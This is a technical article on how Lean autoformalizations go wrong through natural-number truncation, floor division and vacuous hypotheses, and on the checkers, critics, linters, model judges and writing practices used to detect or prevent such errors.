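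Of the 10 errors, 2 remained from the original 16 and 8 were new, on other problems. Four of the new errors were on problems where Lean had rejected a first attempt that had the wrong meaning. With feedback, the model found a version that compiled but still had the wrong meaning. The same thing happens when an author changes a variable to ℕ just to get rid of a type mismatch. Three more of the new errors were on problems that the model had formalized correctly in one attempt.

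It is less clear why 14 of the 16 silent errors disappeared. Lean had accepted all 16 statements in the one-attempt condition, so it produced no error messages for them. The model may have written something different the second time, or the judge may have reached a different verdict. Results from a third method support this explanation. When the model wrote four versions of each statement without seeing any messages, and the first version that Lean accepted was kept, 11 of the 16 errors disappeared. Feedback from Lean therefore explains little of the drop in silent errors.

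Only two of the original 16 remained, and in both cases the reference was wrong. One problem is to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is not an integer. The model wrote each term as `(1 : Rat) / k`, correctly placing the rational type inside the sum. The reference had `n + 2` in every denominator instead of a number that changes from term to term.

The study also includes 244 competition problems from miniF2F, which the judge assessed only for the one-attempt condition. Lean accepted 187 of the statements, and 24 of those, about one in eight, had the wrong meaning. The study doesn't count number-type errors separately, so it doesn't show whether feedback makes them more or less frequent. The model received feedback only while writing and was never trained on it, so the study also can't show what an autoformalizer would learn from a reward for code that compiles.

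### What a trained critic changes

A critic is a model that compares a formal statement with the original problem. Unlike Lean, it can flag a variable that should be real or a division that rounds down.

Peng and colleagues trained their critics partly with reinforcement learning, on 4,000 statements that experts had labelled correct or incorrect. The reward was 1 if the critic's verdict matched the label and its answer was in the required format, and 0 otherwise. This reward improves the critic's judgement but doesn't train the autoformalizer. In their system, an existing autoformalizer keeps producing new statements until both Lean and the critic accept one.

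People then checked the results for 50 competition problems:

- with a single attempt, 38% were correct
- with new attempts until Lean accepted the statement, 54% were correct
- with new attempts until Lean and the critic both accepted it, 84% were correct

The critic's gain of 30 percentage points was almost twice the gain from Lean alone. But the test is small and doesn't show which kinds of error the critic removed. In a separate sample of 500 problems, the critic had accepted a statement for only 264 after up to 200 attempts each. Such filtering can make a training set more accurate, but it may also leave out the problems that are hardest to formalize.

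The method produced a training set of 285,957 statements. People checked samples from each source, and between 69% and 100% of the statements were correct, depending on the source. The largest source, a collection of problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, supplied 199,982 statements, and 73% of its sample was correct. If the sample is representative, this source alone contains about 54,000 incorrect statements. The paper describes its standard as strict, and the errors are of all kinds, not just wrong number types and misplaced casts. Still, a large training set can contain many faulty statements even after Lean and a critic have accepted every one.

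More detailed criticism may help an autoformalizer correct itself. Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 problems, with eight attempts at each. Initially, 42 problems had at least one correct attempt. When their diagnostic model told the autoformalizer what kind of error it had made and where, and supplied a corrected statement, that number rose to 49 after three rounds. It rose to 44 when the autoformalizer learned only that a statement was wrong. Lean accepted more than 95% of the revised attempts in both conditions, so compilation failures don't explain the difference.

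Part of the advantage may come from the corrected statement, which the autoformalizer could copy. As in CriticLean, Wang and colleagues trained the model that finds errors and left the autoformalizer unchanged. They suggest that their diagnoses could serve as a training signal but don't test this, so their work doesn't show whether an autoformalizer trained on such criticism would make fewer number-type errors.

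## What finds or prevents them?

A program can look for risky operations in elaborated expressions, because the elaborated form of `a - b` shows whether the subtraction truncates and the source text doesn't.

### Checking the elaborated statement

Ammanamanchi and colleagues built several checkers that each try to prove the safety condition for one operation. The audit's subtraction checker, for example, tries to prove b ≤ a.

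| Operation | Condition to prove |
|---|---|
| `a - b` on ℕ | b ≤ a |
| `Int.toNat x` | 0 ≤ x |
| `a / b` and `a % b` | b ≠ 0 |
| `Real.sqrt x` | 0 ≤ x |

The checker tries to prove the condition with three tactics. `assumption` looks for it among the hypotheses, `simp` applies simplification lemmas, and `omega` does linear arithmetic on whole numbers. For `n - 1`, the condition is 1 ≤ n, which `omega` can prove if the theorem has the hypothesis `0 < n`. Without that hypothesis, the checker prints a warning.

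According to the audit, the tactics prove about 60% of the conditions that hold, so many safe operations still produce warnings. The tactics can fail to prove a condition because it is part of a definition or a type, such as a type of positive reals. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore labelled 55 warnings by hand and asked language models to review them. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83.3% of them correctly but dismissed five genuine problems. DeepSeek-V3 dismissed almost no warnings and scored 68.5%, about the same as trusting every warning.

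The table's check for `/` only rules out a zero divisor, so a division that leaves a remainder still passes. The audit has a separate check for rounding, which the paper describes in one place as a check on numerals, such as 1/4, and in another as a check for division on ℤ. The next table shows what each version would catch, assuming that the check on numerals includes ℕ, the default type of a bare 1/4.

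| Expression | Check on numerals | Check on ℤ |
|---|---|---|
| `x ^ (3/2)` | warning | no warning, because 3/2 is on ℕ |
| `b / g` with natural variables | no warning | no warning |
| `i / j` with integer variables | no warning | warning |

Neither detects a ratio of natural-number variables. The problem about boys and girls, with `b / g = 3 / 2`, would probably still produce a warning, because the other check can't prove that `g` is nonzero. But adding `0 < g` removes the warning and leaves the rounding in place.

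### Warnings while writing

A linter is a program that warns about suspicious code as the author writes it. In the forum thread *not understanding deliberate error with `ring` over ℕ* (rzeta0, 2024), Damiano Testa presented papercut, a prototype linter for Mathlib. It underlines a suspicious operation and explains the convention, for instance that "Division in ℕ is actually the floor of the division". Testa's examples include `a / b` with natural variables, which the audit's rounding check appears to miss.

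The prototype ignores the hypotheses, so it also flags subtractions that can't truncate and divisions that are always exact. Yaël Dillies proposed that a linter give no warning when a hypothesis rules out the filler value. For subtraction, that hypothesis is `b ≤ a`. For natural-number division, Dillies's example uses the conditions `b ≤ a` and `b ≠ 0`, but `a = 7` and `b = 2` satisfy both, and 7/2 still rounds down to 3. The linter would need a hypothesis that `b` divides `a`.

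Testa called this kind of context awareness possible but tricky. Testa's talk about Mathlib's linters, *Lint Together* (2025), lists papercut as a prototype. In May 2025, Testa wrote in the thread Voss had started that the linter was dormant because context awareness had proved too difficult. The audit's checkers, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues have made public, do take hypotheses into account.

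### Looking for a counterexample

A counterexample proves that the theorem is false, whereas a warning only means that an operation might go wrong. The audit's counterexample checker tries small values and has Lean compute whether, for each one, the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. The value t = 2 is a counterexample to the formalized claim that t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 exactly when t = 2.

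Mathlib has had a tactic that searches for counterexamples, formerly named `slim_check` and now `plausible`. rzeta0 started a thread after changing the variables in (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b² from integers to naturals and expecting the identity to fail. Testa ran `slim_check`, which found no counterexample, and Kyle Miller then posted a proof. If a is smaller than b, both sides truncate to 0. The papercut linter would warn about both subtractions, although the theorem is true.

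Real numbers are harder to test. Lean has no general procedure for computing whether two real numbers are equal, and Mario Carneiro says this is why `slim_check` can't test theorems about them. Henrik Böving says Isabelle's Nitpick is more advanced because it translates the search into a logic problem for a specialized solver. Lean could also pass problems to an outside solver, but Eric Wieser warns that the solver might not model Lean's filler values correctly. For example, a solver that treated 1/2 as one half would test the intended problem instead of the one in the file.

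Trying to prove the negation is a more general method. A prover can use algebra to construct a real counterexample that no list of small integers contains, such as r = −8u³ in the miniF2F problem about cube roots. FormalMATH's quality control used this method and still missed item 5164. A failed attempt doesn't show that the statement is true, because the prover may have missed a proof of the negation.

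Neither method finds a statement that a wrong type has made trivially true, because it has no counterexample. Carneiro also explains why a linter can't simply report easy theorems. People state them on purpose, and the most common proof in Mathlib is `rfl`, which applies when both sides of an equation are the same by definition.

### Testing for trivial statements

A line of code posted by Mellit (2024), in *Fermat Last theorem by omega*, appears to prove Fermat's Last Theorem with one tactic. In essentials:

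```lean
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hn : 2 - n < 0)
    (hpos : 0 < x * y * z) : x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := by omega
```

The hypothesis `hn` is supposed to mean that n is greater than 2. No natural number is less than 0, so `hn` can never hold, and `omega` can close the goal from `hn` alone.

An author can check for contradictory hypotheses by replacing the conclusion with `False` and running a prover. If the proof succeeds, the hypotheses contradict each other. Tyler Josephson described doing this routinely with another theorem prover, using 1 = 0 as the conclusion. The audit's checker for vacuous theorems runs a quick version of this test with `omega` and `simp`, which should catch Mellit's hypothesis and x/2 + x/2 = 7. It would probably miss the FormalMATH problem about sums over divisors, where the contradiction appears only after someone sets n = 0 in a hypothesis.

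Jireh Loreaux pointed out in the same thread that no program can confirm in general that a set of hypotheses is consistent, so failing to find a contradiction doesn't prove that there is none. An author can show that the hypotheses are consistent by proving that the intended solution satisfies all of them. For x/2 + x/2 = 7, the intended solution is 7, but division on ℕ rounds down, so the left side becomes 3 + 3 and the proof fails.

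A statement can also be trivial even when its hypotheses are consistent, because its conclusion is too easy to prove. Replacing the conclusion with a deliberately wrong one exposes many of these cases. If the prover can prove both the wrong answer and the right one, the statement doesn't depend on the answer. The table applies the three tests to faulty statements from earlier sections, assuming a capable prover.

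| Faulty statement | Counterexample | Contradiction | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| t² − 12t + 180 = 160 exactly when t = 2, on ℕ | t = 2 | none | "exactly when t = 3" is not provable |
| if x/2 + x/2 = 7, then x = 7, on ℕ | none | found | x = 100 is provable |
| ∑ 1/(k(k + 1)) = n/(n + 1), on ℕ | none | none | n/(n + 2) is provable |
| if n² is even, then n is even, on ℝ | none | none | "n is odd" is provable |

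### Asking a model to compare the two versions

All of these tests use only the formal statement, but a language model can also read the original problem. In the audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models the original and formal versions of 92 problems. For each of six error categories, they gave the models a description and a few examples, then asked whether the formal version had an error of that kind.

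The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of errors that the model finds). A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Domain mismatch, with reasoning | Domain mismatch, without | Definition mismatch, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

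Most of the weakness comes from false alarms. Over all six categories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. Some of the false alarms may be disagreements about the category. The instructions tell the model to answer no if the error belongs in another category, and the audit's categories divide number-type errors inconsistently. A model that flags a truncated subtraction as a specification error therefore gets no credit for finding it. Stronger models are also now available.

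The judges are cheap enough for a first pass. Running Gemini Flash without reasoning on all 92 problems cost 48 cents. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend running the static checkers first and a model second, then leaving the final decision to a person.

FormalRx-8B, the diagnostic model from Wang and colleagues, does much better on its own test set of 7,030 examples. Its F1 is 0.88 for deciding whether the two versions match and 0.71 for naming the error. It locates 75% of the errors and corrects 73%. The 0.71 covers all 28 error categories, so the score for truncation errors alone could be higher or lower. The errors in the test set are also artificial, like those in the training data, and the mistakes that people and autoformalizers make may be harder to recognize.

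The 2026 FormalRx Challenge was also based on Wang and colleagues' categories. One entry, described in *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026), uses a language model to compare the two versions and adds fixed rules about substituted symbols when classifying the error. These rules seem well suited to a change from ℤ to ℕ, which may replace only one symbol.

### Translating back into English

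Another kind of automated judge has a model translate the formal statement back into English and then compares the result with the original problem. This is a poor way to find number-type errors. For example, a model might naturally translate the faulty statement `IsLeast {n : ℕ | n / 9 > 1 / 2} 5` as "5 is the smallest natural number n for which n/9 is greater than 1/2". This matches the original problem, but it is true, while the Lean statement is false. In English, n/9 means an exact quotient, so the translation hides the error unless the model writes that `/` drops the remainder. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of back-translation in general.

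Ospanov and colleagues compared human experts with an automated judge that works this way, developed for the autoformalizer Herald. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the judge passed 97.5% of Herald's translations on the test half of miniF2F and 97.1% on the other half. The experts accepted 62.7% and 69.7%, respectively. They rejected translations for errors of every kind, so the gap doesn't measure number-type errors specifically.

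The figures for a single attempt, also judged by a language model, look quite different. All of these are for the test half.

| Autoformalizer and attempts | Automated judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Herald, one | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald, up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina, one | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina, up to 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The judge was stricter than the experts when the autoformalizer had one attempt, and much stricter for Kimina. Its pass rates were near-perfect only when the autoformalizer had repeated attempts, which also gave the judge up to 128 chances to accept a wrong formalization. For Herald, the extra attempts raised the judge's pass rate by 48 percentage points and the experts' by 7.

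### Comparing with a reference statement

If a correct formalization of the problem already exists, a program can compare the new statement with it. Equivalent statements can look different, so the metric BEq and its extension BEq+ check whether a restricted set of tactics can prove each statement from the other.

This reliably detects an error that makes the new statement false, because no valid proof leads from a true statement to a false one. For example, with 5 as the answer, the natural-number version of the n/9 problem is false and a correct reference is true.

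Errors that leave the statement true are harder, because any two true theorems imply each other. Compare these two lines:

```lean
(1/2 : ℝ) + 1/3 ≤ 1
1/2 + 1/3 ≤ 1
```

The first line states that 5/6 is at most 1, and the second that 0 is at most 1. A tactic that can do arithmetic proves either line without using the other, so a test that allows such a tactic would count them as equivalent. Restricting the tactics reduces this risk but also makes the test reject correct statements. For example, `2 * n > 9` and `(n : ℝ) / 9 > 1 / 2` are equivalent for a natural number `n`, but proving this takes a few steps of algebra with casts. Wang and colleagues say that reference-based comparisons like this have high precision but low recall, so they miss many correct translations.

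The reference can be wrong, as it was in both silent errors that remained in Dai and colleagues' experiment. If the reference and the new statement both use floor division where the problem needs ordinary division, the test will pass even though both are wrong.

### Writing the statement to avoid the error

Voss compiled a list of pitfalls with the Lean community, which has been on the community's website since June 2025. The list covers integer division and truncated subtraction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend checking new datasets for the problems it describes.

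#### Give every fraction a type

Suppose one pipe fills a third of a tank per hour and another fills a sixth. Together they take 2 hours.

```lean
-- Before: h says 0 = 1
theorem tank (t : ℕ) (h : (1/3 + 1/6) * t = 1) : t = 2 := by sorry

-- After
theorem tank (t : ℝ) (h : ((1/3 : ℝ) + (1/6 : ℝ)) * t = 1) :
    t = 2 := by sorry
```

Because `t` is real, Lean would make both fractions real even without the ascriptions. The ascriptions still keep the fractions correct if someone later changes `t` to a natural number or moves the sum into a separate definition.

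#### Multiply out denominators

If the mean of three natural numbers is 7, their sum is 21. Writing the hypothesis with `/` on natural numbers also allows sums of 22 and 23.

```lean
-- Before
(h : (a + b + c) / 3 = 7)

-- After
(h : a + b + c = 3 * 7)
```

If a denominator contains a variable, the author also has to state that the denominator isn't 0. Cross-multiplying x/y = 2/3 gives `3 * x = 2 * y`, which x = y = 0 satisfies, so the statement needs `0 < y`. In an inequality, the denominators have to be positive, since multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

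#### Use integers or reals with a condition

The only positive integer with n² − n − 6 = 0 is 3.

```lean
-- Before: false, because n = 1 satisfies both hypotheses
theorem root (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) (h : n ^ 2 - n - 6 = 0) :
    n = 3 := by sorry

-- After
theorem root (n : ℤ) (hn : 0 < n) (h : n ^ 2 - n - 6 = 0) :
    n = 3 := by sorry
```

In the second version, the condition `0 < n` (`hn`) excludes −2, another root of the equation over the integers.

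Sometimes the author can keep ℕ and avoid the subtraction. In Voss's thread, Terence Tao recommended replacing a claim about every n ≥ 1 with a claim about n + 1 for every n. Each `n - 1` then becomes `n`.

```lean
-- Before
∀ n : ℕ, 1 ≤ n → 2 ∣ n * (n - 1)

-- After
∀ n : ℕ, 2 ∣ (n + 1) * n
```

#### Test small values

Lean can list the natural numbers below 8 that satisfy the equation from the faulty version of `root`:

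```lean
#eval (List.range 8).filter (fun n => n ^ 2 - n - 6 = 0)
-- [0, 1, 2, 3]
```

The list should contain only 3. Testing a whole range is safer than choosing a few values by hand, because the intended answer often passes even when the number type is wrong. Here 3 satisfies the equation on both ℕ and ℤ.

This kind of listing doesn't work for real numbers, but the author can test individual values with `norm_num`. The test has to use the type that the theorem declares. These two lines test t = 2 in the tank problem:

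```lean
example : (1/3 + 1/6) * (2 : ℕ) = 1 := by norm_num   -- fails
example : (1/3 + 1/6) * (2 : ℝ) = 1 := by norm_num   -- succeeds
```

If the theorem declares `t` as a natural number and the author tests only the second line, the test succeeds and the error stays in the theorem.
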